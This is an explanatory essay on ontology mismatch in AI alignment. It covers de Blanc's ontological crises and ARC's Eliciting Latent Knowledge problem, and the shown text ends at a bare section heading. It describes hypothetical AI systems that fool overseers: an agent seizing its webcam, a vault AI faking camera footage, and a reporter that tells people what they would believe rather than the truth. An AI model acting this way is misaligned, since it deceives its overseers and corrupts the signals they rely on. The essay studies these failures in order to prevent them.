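# Ontology mismatch in AI alignment: from ontological crises to eliciting latent knowledge

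## When a goal is written in terms of a world model that is replaced

Ontology mismatch is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In this literature, an ontology is the set of states, objects and variables an agent uses to model the world. Two ontologies can describe the same world with different variables, so a goal or question that makes sense in one may have no clear meaning in the other.

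The problem has come up in two forms. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world, and called this event an ontological crisis. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get honest answers out of a trained network whose world model nobody designed. De Blanc's form is simpler, and small enough to work through by hand.

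Suppose someone opens the fridge and wonders whether the milk is still good. She cannot observe its freshness directly, but she can read the date, smell the carton and look for lumps. Freshness is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that helps explain what people do observe. She could draw the fridge's temperature and the milk's age, freshness, smell and lumps as dots, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The result is a Bayes net, and it lets her reason backwards from a sour smell to the likely state of the milk. Her preference for fresh milk is a utility function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is.

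Now she learns some microbiology. The carton holds several kinds of bacteria in varying numbers, some of which make people ill and some of which make yoghurt. Her new model has no variable for "fresh", so it is no longer clear what she wants. People usually cope with such cases, though not always. *Ontological Crisis*, a wiki article on the forum LessWrong, where much of this discussion took place, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that came from the old picture of the world stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences on the new one.

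### Temperature without atoms

De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argues that a programmer who writes a utility function by hand has to look at the agent's ontology and decide which states are good, so the programmer must understand that ontology. Programmers typically understand an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one the agent has learned from experience. However, an agent that can never change its ontology is not very powerful. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that starts with a model its designers understand, has a goal defined in terms of that model, and later moves to a better model.

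His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, utility depends on the temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The utility function still takes the movement of atoms as its input, but the new model doesn't provide it.

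Human physicists can avoid this problem because quantum statistical mechanics has its own definition of temperature. One could argue that the evidence that drives an agent to a new theory will usually also provide a way to translate the old concepts. Special relativity, for instance, came with its own rule for adding velocities. But physicists worked out these translations knowing what they wanted the old concepts for. An agent that learns a new model because it predicts better has no translation until somebody gives it a procedure for making one.

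One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal over the agent's percepts, the raw data from its sensors, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model is replaced. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, does this by always trying to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

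The article *environmental goals* describes designers who want one apricot on a plate, but whose agent receives only a camera image of the room and a reward from a person with a button. *Ontology identification* supposes that somebody wants AIXI to make diamonds. The nearest available goal is to have it seek pictures of diamonds, which it can do by building a device that seizes its own webcam and feeds it pictures. So the goal has to refer to the world through some model, and we still have to ask what happens when that model changes.

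### Translating the goal

De Blanc's method applies to what he calls finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and that state produces an observation with some probability. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probability of each next state from each current state. A single output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models share only their lists of possible actions and observations, which stay fixed because de Blanc treats them as properties of the agent's body.

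The utility function U assigns numbers to states of the old ontology, O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of the new ontology, O₁, back to states of O₀. The new utility function is U∘φ, which applies φ to a new state and then U to the result. Because φ is stochastic, the result is a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average of U under that distribution.

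De Blanc sets three requirements for φ, the map between the two models' states. It should depend on the structure of the models and not on the labels given to their states. If the two models are isomorphic, so that relabelling the states of one turns it into the other, φ should be that relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism. De Blanc expects the third case to matter because both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and hence each other. The method therefore relies on the new ontology being a fairly small revision of the old one, which is a strong assumption for atoms and quantum states.

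To find φ, he introduces a second map from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With these two maps, each model can be used to simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the maps are good, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ is close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. Computer scientists call this kind of relationship between models bisimulation.

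"Close" needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution P and an approximation Q it is the sum, over all outcomes i, of P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q gives low probability to things that P makes likely. Where P makes one outcome certain, it comes to minus the logarithm of the probability that Q gave to that outcome. Writing D for the sum of these divergences over the columns of a matrix, the method picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

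Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The output terms here follow de Blanc's prose because his printed formula puts a translation map on both sides of each output matrix, and matrices of those sizes cannot be multiplied.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on one example. An agent models its world as a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

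Intuitively the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that one might, at a stretch, argue for the cell one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. Anything else would be strange. He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which means starting from random numbers and keeping small changes that lower the total, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
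|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how one new cell maps to the old corridor. The ends map to the ends, the cells next to the ends map to their counterparts, and the new middle cell splits about evenly between the two old interior cells. The old goal gives utility 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the rest. The new utilities are therefore the bottom row, which is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the goal carries over exactly.

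The simulation is rougher than this suggests. If the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, it reaches new cell 3. To predict this through the old model, φ sends new cell 2 to old cell 2, and the move leads to old cell 3. The printed φ⁻¹ then sends old cell 3 to new cell 3, the true outcome, with probability only 0.283, and to new cell 4 with probability 0.715. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the original information, which is fair for most cells, but the middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to return as either one of its neighbours. Some loss is unavoidable because five states cannot all stay distinct when they are translated into four and back.

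None of this affects the goal of standing at the right end, because the agent can observe the right end. One row of A₁ gives the probabilities of the observation "right end" in the new cells as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The matching row of A₀φ is the bottom row of φ, so the output term determines that row without help from the transition matrices. The goal in the example amounts to "have the right-end observation", which is a goal about percepts, the kind de Blanc set out to avoid. A proper test needs a goal about something the sensors do not show.

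The interior cells provide an example, since they all look alike to the agent. The goal of standing in the second cell from the left translates to the second row of φ: 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The new second cell gets a utility of 1 and the new middle cell gets about half that. If the designers meant "one step from the left wall", the middle cell should get nothing. If they meant a spot a third of the way along, the target should lie between new cells 2 and 3, and giving both some utility is defensible. The method can't distinguish these intentions because its only inputs are the two models and a list of utilities.

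The half mark is harmless as long as the agent can walk to cell 2, but it matters when the agent has to weigh risks. An agent that maximises expected utility would rather stay in the middle cell for certain than accept a 50% chance of reaching cell 2 and otherwise getting nothing, although nobody chose that trade-off. Graded goals are distorted too. If the old cells have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that every step to the right is worth the same, the new cells get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The steps at the ends are then worth about twice as much as the steps in the middle. The distortions in this small corridor are small, but that is a worry in itself because designers may not notice them. As LessWrong's article points out, changes that follow an ontological crisis could go undetected until something goes wrong.

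### Objections to the method

De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said that it covers only one class of models and is not computationally tractable for large ones. Even a world model with thirty yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and a map between two such models has about a billion billion entries. A Bayes net can describe a model of that size compactly by recording only which variables depend on which, but de Blanc's method works on a flat list of states, and he left mappings between larger, structured ontologies to others. He also left open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different length, and when the models are continuous. The method cannot handle the temperature example that opens the paper and motivates the work, because that example involves at least some of these problems.

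De Blanc's hill-climbing program found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and he reported the best. This is a problem because each optimum is a different φ, and a different φ can mean a different goal. In most engineering, a slightly worse optimum only means slightly worse performance.

Readers raised other doubts soon after the paper came out, in a discussion opened by jimrandomh (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One commenter agreed that the problem is important but called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical questions. A second commenter liked the general idea but found much of the detail unmotivated. This commenter asked why the paper used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical,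 and wondered whether an AI would behave erratically as it changed ontologies.

That second worry can be partly answered. De Blanc's total includes both directions of simulation, so swapping the old and new models, along with their maps, leaves it unchanged even though the divergence is asymmetric. But the method doesn't guarantee that an agent that goes from a first model to a second and then a third will end up with the same utilities as one that goes directly to the third. I think the first reply is too quick to count against trying an algorithm at all, because the corridor's half marks are informative only because a definite algorithm produces them.

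A later blog post, *Ontological Crises* (2018), complains that descriptions of these crises typically use examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. This applies to de Blanc's corridor example, where he could check his answer against intuition because everybody agrees about the right end of a corridor. Reproducing obvious answers in easy cases gives little reason to trust a method where people have no settled view. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt and says a great deal of work remains on the question of which changes to a model's variables leave its answers the same.

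Another objection is that the agent's world model may never be replaced. If the designers write the agent's prior (its initial probabilities over ways the world might be) and its utility function in the same ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology. When surprising evidence comes in, the agent either grows more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, builds a model of the new phenomena out of the old ontology's parts, much as one computer can emulate another. The utility function continues to apply, so there is no point at which a crisis occurs.

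This is correct about that design, but the design mostly moves the problem elsewhere. An agent that believes in classical atoms and uses them to emulate quantum physics still assigns a number to every state, but that number may no longer track what the designers meant by temperature. A deliberate version of the idea lets the agent build any predictive model but requires it to assign value in its original concepts. It has the same problem, because the agent still needs φ to map the new model's states to those concepts.

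De Blanc partly anticipated this point. He suggested that, in practice, designers could specify a family of ontologies and translate the goal into all of them before switching the agent on. At the end of the paper, he also considered dropping the distinction between uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the state. The agent would then have one large model with utilities for some of its states, and would have to extend them to the others.

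### Sensors that show the wrong thing

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues call de Blanc's paper the first writeup they know of on ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of an AI's world model correspond to human concepts. They also raise the most damaging objection to his method, in a footnote. In their counterexample, somebody has tampered with the sensors in a state X of the new model, so that the situation looks to a human like state Y. The designers would want φ to send X to "a situation where the sensors look like Y". But the bisimulation objective does best when φ sends X to Y itself, because that exactly reproduces the behaviour the human model expects.

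A simplified version of de Blanc's temperature goal shows this in numbers. The old model has two states, warm and cold, and a thermometer that reads 20 degrees when the state is warm and 10 when it is cold. The goal assigns a utility of 1 to warm and 0 to cold. The new model adds a third state, in which the room is cold and the thermometer is stuck at 20. In the old model each state has its own reading, so A₀ is the identity matrix and A₀φ equals φ. The output term D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) is then zero only if φ equals A₁. In A₁, the stuck state reads 20 degrees with certainty, so φ maps it to "warm" with certainty, and a cold room with a broken thermometer gets a utility of 1.

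Adding a "faulty thermometer" state to the old model may not help. People will probably imagine a faulty thermometer as one whose readings drift or flicker. Well-faked readings do neither, so the ordinary "warm" state predicts them better than the "faulty thermometer" state does.

The method can therefore bring back the fault that de Blanc found in AIXI. He wanted goals to be about the world because an agent may manipulate its percepts. But his two models share only the agent's actions and the observations that follow, and a map fitted to those alone will treat a convincing fake as the real thing.

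The transition terms offer some protection. If opening a window lowers the reading in a truly warm room but not in the one with the stuck thermometer, the two states behave differently, and mapping one to the other is penalized. This works only while some available action would expose the fake. A later Alignment Research Center post, *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, describes a "delusion box", in which the sensors that would record an experiment's result are compromised too and no sequence of actions repairs them. The method fails there because every test the agent could run comes out as it would in the good state. Christiano and colleagues expected that none of this would surprise de Blanc, who had not claimed a worst-case solution.

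## The gap between a trained model's concepts and ours

In de Blanc's corridor example, the agent revises its own model, and a programmer can read the old and new models as tables of numbers. A network trained on large amounts of data is much harder to work with, because nobody wrote its world model, which forms during training, and the ontology it has to match is in people's heads. Humans now have to translate between the two, working out how the network's variables relate to the things they care about.

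Several writers had begun to describe this version of the problem before the Alignment Research Center took it up. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) considered an agent scored on how many carbon atoms it binds to four other carbon atoms. Even for this simple goal, somebody has to find what represents atoms in a learned model, and he expected the match to be "convoluted and full of edge cases". In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes not knowing what diamonds are ultimately made of from knowing exactly but being unable to find them in the agent's model. He expected trouble well before an AI discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would already break the link to the goal.

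John Wentworth then argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are mostly about latent variables in human world models, such as the happiness of people we will never meet. Those variables may not match anything in an AI's model, or even anything in the real world, since a person can want ghosts to be happy. When ARC announced its report a year later, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

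### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that runs the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate well. The AI's central component, the predictor, is a network that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, another model learns to predict their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted score.

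This search favours any plan that makes the footage look good. Most of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a copy can score as well as one that stops a robber. More cameras would make faking harder, but the owners would have to keep adding them as the system found new ways to fool them.

However, a predictor that correctly forecasts a normal-looking picture after an elaborate theft must in some way represent the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues start from any network trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. They ask for a modified network that performs the original task about as well, takes similar time to run and similar computation to train, and also answers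 questions in ordinary language. It must not give an answer when it unambiguously "knows" a better one.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define knowledge and instead judges case by case whether a model knows something. A failure is clearest when the question is about something concrete, the model can use the relevant words correctly elsewhere, and its forecast is accurate only because it takes into account a fact that its answer denies.

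### Two ways to answer the same questions

The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions from it. People can't label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and its plans, including clumsy attempts at tampering, are simple enough for anyone to see what happened. They hope that a reporter that is right about these cases will also be right about the hard ones.

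To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with their own Bayes net. The predictor fixes the first part of the video and the actions, works out probabilities for everything else in its net, and reads off the second part of the video. A human labeller sees the whole video and the actions, and infers the values of human variables such as "where the diamond is". The predictor may have no such variable. It might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

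One possible reporter is the direct translator, which maps the predictor's variables to human concepts and uses them to answer. Here it would search the points in space for the diamond and check whether its location counts as inside the vault. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a human would believe after seeing them.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates the danger with a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Here is how the two reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in a few such episodes:

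| Episode | Camera picture | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the door shuts and the robber gives up | Diamond on its stand | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the robber walks out with the diamond | Empty stand | No | No |
| Training: the robber takes the diamond and tapes up a crooked photo | A photo with its edges showing | No | No |
| After training: the diamond goes, behind a flawless photo | Diamond on its stand | No | Yes |

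An example with invented numbers explains the last row. Suppose that, before watching the second part of the video, a person gives the diamond a 90% chance of staying safe, a 9.9% chance of a theft that shows on camera and a 0.1% chance of a theft behind a perfect fake. Seeing the diamond on screen rules out the visible theft, so the person's probability that it is safe rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.001), or about 99.9%. The human simulator reproduces this sensible belief. The predictor has worked through the actions and puts nearly all its probability on the theft, so the direct translator answers "no".

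In the first three rows, both reporters match every human label, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. De Blanc's method had the same problem with the stuck thermometer.

Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, which copies them and so scores better than the direct translator. Yudkowsky had described the cause in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. A label comes at the end of a causal chain that runs from a strawberry, through the person who sees it, to the button that person presses, and the designers want the AI to learn about the strawberry. Christiano and colleagues expect careful labelling can deal with much of this problem, for instance by penalizing only answers that people are confident are wrong. They concentrate on the case where the labels are perfect and the human simulator still fits them.

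*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) supports that choice. It proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents is never certain to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The proof assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables, so the ambiguity between the two reporters exists even without an ontology mismatch. The mismatch becomes important when people try to remove the ambiguity with better labels.

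### Three attempts at better labels

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it would produce a bad reporter. The builder's natural next move is to find cases where a human observer would be fooled but somebody still knows the truth.

The vault's operator could supply them. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human might think of. The operator exploits number 9. An observer considers numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the camera is fine. If the operator writes the labels, a reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong.

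The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter can detect the operator's trick whenever the predictor has. But it still uses only human concepts, so if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about, the reporter will answer that nothing is wrong.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the distinction between the two reporters. It proposes training a language model under varying levels of oversight, in the hope of drawing on the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator during deployment. If the model's idea of an ideal evaluator is a very careful human with human concepts, the transistor attack would get past that evaluator too.

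The builder can try to improve human concepts. AI assistants could speed up science until people understand whatever the predictor understands, and an operator with that knowledge could stage and label much subtler attacks. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these proposals work.

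Their objection is that science may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent finds whatever predicts well, while science proceeds by steps that people can follow. A successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, might take far less computation to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK should add only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor, since otherwise developers will be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, people may never learn everything the predictor knows, and a reporter that reasons with the best science they can develop will pass every test they set.

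The third attempt, called imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to improve the human model directly. It searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. Ideally, it would add variables for the behaviour of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were.

But the best-predicting net may contain no node for "diamond". Or it may keep a node with that name but change what it stands for, which is worse if nobody notices. With either kind of ontology mismatch, people could use the new net to forecast the video but not to tell whether the diamond is in the room, so they could label only the observations.

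Christiano and colleagues see some hope of matching a model's concepts to ours. They compare the situation to receiving the code that runs our universe, with enough computing power to run it and watch ourselves walk about. Discovering that code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but once we had it, we might match its parts to everyday objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious when we saw it. The analogy doesn't explain how to recognise the right match in an arbitrary model, though, and without such a test there is nothing to train a reporter on. So they turn from better data to regularizers, which are penalties that might favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data.

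### How the concepts might differ

In the most familiar kind of mismatch, the AI's model is at a lower level than ours. For example, people think about solid objects and fluids while the AI models atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI models vibrating strings. Most examples from de Blanc, Soares and Yudkowsky are of this kind. Christiano and colleagues find it useful for simple illustrations but unlikely in practice. They also expect it to be easier to handle than most mismatches, because scientists are good at tracking how new structures make up the old ones.

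An AI could also use higher-level abstractions that people lack. It might make long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. It would still be able to predict what individuals say, which is a large part of what a human simulator needs.

The paper's main concern is "messy" mismatches, where the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything we would call abstractions. The AI might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason over a web of correlations with no clear levels. The paper's evidence is that people who look inside large language models recognise some of the structures and computations but not many others.

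That is fairly weak evidence of alien concepts, because a familiar concept stored in an unfamiliar way would also be hard to recognise. The authors find it plausible that models think mostly in human concepts that researchers have not yet located. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives one reason to expect some overlap. Trees form a repeating pattern, so examining one tells you about others, and even an alien with a very different world model could find that useful. It is therefore unclear how much of the difficulty comes from mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in ELK.

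### Which questions need answers

Christiano and colleagues aim for narrow elicitation, which means getting a reporter to correctly answer questions that people already understand, in cases where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. They don't ask the reporter to put every unfamiliar concept into English, which would be unrealistic.

Suppose an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say "yes", even though its model contains no lasting object that corresponds to the chair. If someone has replaced the chair with an identical one, it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. The person needs to know that this ordinary explanation is false, but doesn't need to know how the swap was done.

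Suppose people still blame the flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. It doesn't have to teach anyone about germs. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. The authors wouldn't reject a method because it got miasma wrong, though, since the human concept is too vague to give clear answers. For the same reason, they presumably don't require correct answers about the happiness of ghosts.

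*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that there is a good chance mundane facts are enough for safety, because people can put off the harder questions. To choose between two plans, a person could ask how the next day would go under each, such as whether they would eat and whether anyone would hurt them. They would then pick the plan that leads to the self tomorrow they would rather trust with later decisions. That self would choose a successor in the same way, and after many rounds the successors might be wise enough to judge consequences that nobody today understands. The paper adds that the AI doesn't have to settle borderline cases of whether people are alive and healthy, because something has already gone wrong once that is unclear.

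That last claim is too strong, since doctors already face unclear cases at the end of life that no catastrophe caused. Yudkowsky gives borderline cases more weight in his Arbital article. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition implies an answer about whether chimpanzees are people, even if nobody intended one. Christiano and colleagues would leave such decisions to our wiser successors, which works only if the AI can do without an answer until then. They say it is not at all clear whether the chain of successors leads somewhere good, but that people who grow and change without AI face much the same risk.

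"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that narrow elicitation also doesn't report subtle manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips might show you a ten-second advert that leads you, five years later, to devote your life to making them. You were safe and well fed throughout, and nothing you could have asked about looked wrong. You can't distinguish the advert's effect from chance, so a narrow reporter may describe it as chance.

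Their tentative remedy is to compare many possible futures, in each of which you have seen a different advert. In nearly all of them you would think the paperclip plan a bad one, so the one version of you who likes it is suspect. But they also describe a case where this fails. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, an AI that simply compared futures would trust the mad majority over the sane people breathing ordinary air. The AI would need a further rule, such as a preference for the conditions people are adapted to. It would also have to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may go beyond anything ELK provides.

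### Why study the worst case

A method that fails in some conceivable world can still work in ours. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning algorithm beats the others when averaged over all possible problems, yet neural networks generalise well on many of the problems people give them. Perhaps training on easy questions will produce the direct translator, and the mismatch will never become a problem.

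Christiano and colleagues accept that this might happen but don't want to depend on it. They mainly fear that methods that work on AI at about human level will fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent new ones. Any method that relies on people catching the AI's mistakes could fail this way. Experiments may not reveal the problem, because today's models are too weak to show it.

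They also think the worst case is easier to study. A researcher can reject a dozen strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one, and even a failed search shows which weaknesses to watch for in practice. They respond to the objection that real networks are not Bayes nets by saying it would be odd for a method to work on a messy network and fail on a tidy one.

This last reply is less convincing than the others. A language model learns from human writing, which may push its concepts towards ours, so a method that relies on this could work for language models but fail for an arbitrary Bayes net. The argument about warning time doesn't have this weakness, and it is enough to justify the research even if the worst case is unlikely. Christiano himself gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

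## Training a model to report what it knows

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the SmartVault's easy episodes, so training needs some basis other than those answers for favouring the direct translator.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, formalizes this observation as a theorem. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. In one example, an AI reads a weather report listing temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

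The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman makes an honest but false call. If an agent is capable enough and sees enough to work out the correct answer, its honest answer is also the truthful one. Rewarding truthful answers would then reward honest ones, if developers could always recognise a truthful answer.

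Trainers can't always reward the true answer, so the diagram needs another node for an evaluator, who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. For example, if an engineer evaluates an AI that judges whether code works, and always misses a certain kind of bug, the AI earns the reward by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that performs optimally in such training is an "evaluation simulator", their more general name for the human simulator. This requires the evaluator's mistakes to be predictable. If the engineer mislabels one program in twenty at random, the AI still does best by giving the true answer.

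Now suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code. "Give the true answer" and "give the engineer's answer" are then different goals that lead to the same behaviour in training. A training strategy that does not favour one optimal agent over another may produce an agent with either goal.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from indifference. An indifferent strategy is one that, for all the developers know, might output any of the optimal agents, and one of those is dishonest. The theorem shows that a solution to ELK must prefer some optimal agents to others on grounds other than their answers. It doesn't show that ELK is impossible, despite the paper's title. The theorem also assumes shared variables, so it doesn't cover ontology mismatch, where it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that the agent's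 model lacks.

Real training is not indifferent. Neural networks tend to fit simpler functions first, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* notes in its review of earlier work, but nobody knows whether this tendency favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues tried to add a preference deliberately, using a regularizer R. Training then minimises

error on the questions + λR,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same error, so the one with the lower R wins.

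### Penalizing size

The simplest choice for R is the reporter's complexity, measured for example by the sum of its squared parameters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the direct translator only has to store how each human concept appears in the predictor. Developers could make the direct translator even simpler by training a reporter for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in the room.

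However, the human simulator stays the same size when developers build a bigger predictor, while the translator may grow. For example, a reporter can count the people in a room fairly easily if the predictor represents solid bodies, but less easily if it represents molecules, atoms or fields. With enough layers of description between the predictor's representation and people, the translator becomes larger than the human simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator.

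Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules. It assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid, discards the histories that contradict the observations, and makes forecasts from the rest.

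The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the counts with objects. One kind of object, which players of the game call a glider, adds five to the count and moves diagonally. Another adds four and stays still. Colliding objects turn into an "active" mass, which grows and shrinks at random and emits a glider in 2% of steps.

Someone asks how likely a glider is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a glider and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there at that time. The human simulator works out what counts each history would produce, then reasons from the counts to objects as a person would. The direct translator therefore has to store a cell pattern for every object, while the human simulator has to store the rules people expect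 objects to follow.

A glider fits in a three-by-three square of cells, so nine yes-or-no entries describe it. A 1,000-by-1,000 object needs a million entries, but the human rule for it might still be "moves diagonally", with a longer number for its size. The translator therefore grows in proportion to the number of cells, while Christiano and colleagues argue that the human simulator grows more slowly. For large enough objects, a complexity penalty picks the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. A penalty on computing time could fail in the same way, because the translator has to check every cell, while they assume that people observe larger objects more coarsely.

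These growth rates are assumptions, and a translator might not follow them. A short recipe can generate a large pattern made of small parts in a regular arrangement. A translator could also store a few facts about an object and search for whatever fits them. The same paper considers this approach for diamonds, which a reporter might describe as rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. But "whatever people would take for a diamond" may fit those facts equally well, so the search could return the human simulator.

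### Penalizing computation

The human simulator has to compute what a person would infer from the video before it can answer even one question. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the direct translator may only need to look up the answer. Penalizing computation time might therefore favor the direct translator. A larger predictor does more of the reasoning in advance, which could help the translator, but if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even a simple question might require looking at many of them.

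The human simulator still needs little computation if the training episodes are easy to interpret in human terms. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but they may be too hard for the direct translator as well. Developers would need a dataset of questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for a system that knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

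They also considered the order in which the predictor computes its variables. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips. A predictor that simulates events in order represents the theft before it represents the rip. The direct translator can answer at that point, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will reveal the theft. The penalty would therefore count all the computation needed to reach the variables that a reporter reads. It would also count the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the predictor's calculations without penalty.

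But rewarding early answers creates a shortcut. Suppose the robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft may or may not happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours it.

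This reporter contains part of what the developers want, because it sometimes checks on the actual diamond. The authors hoped to force bad reporters to learn direct translation as one of their methods, then extract the translation and discard the rest. They thought this was plausible but estimated a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough to make this work.

### Comparing predictors and episodes

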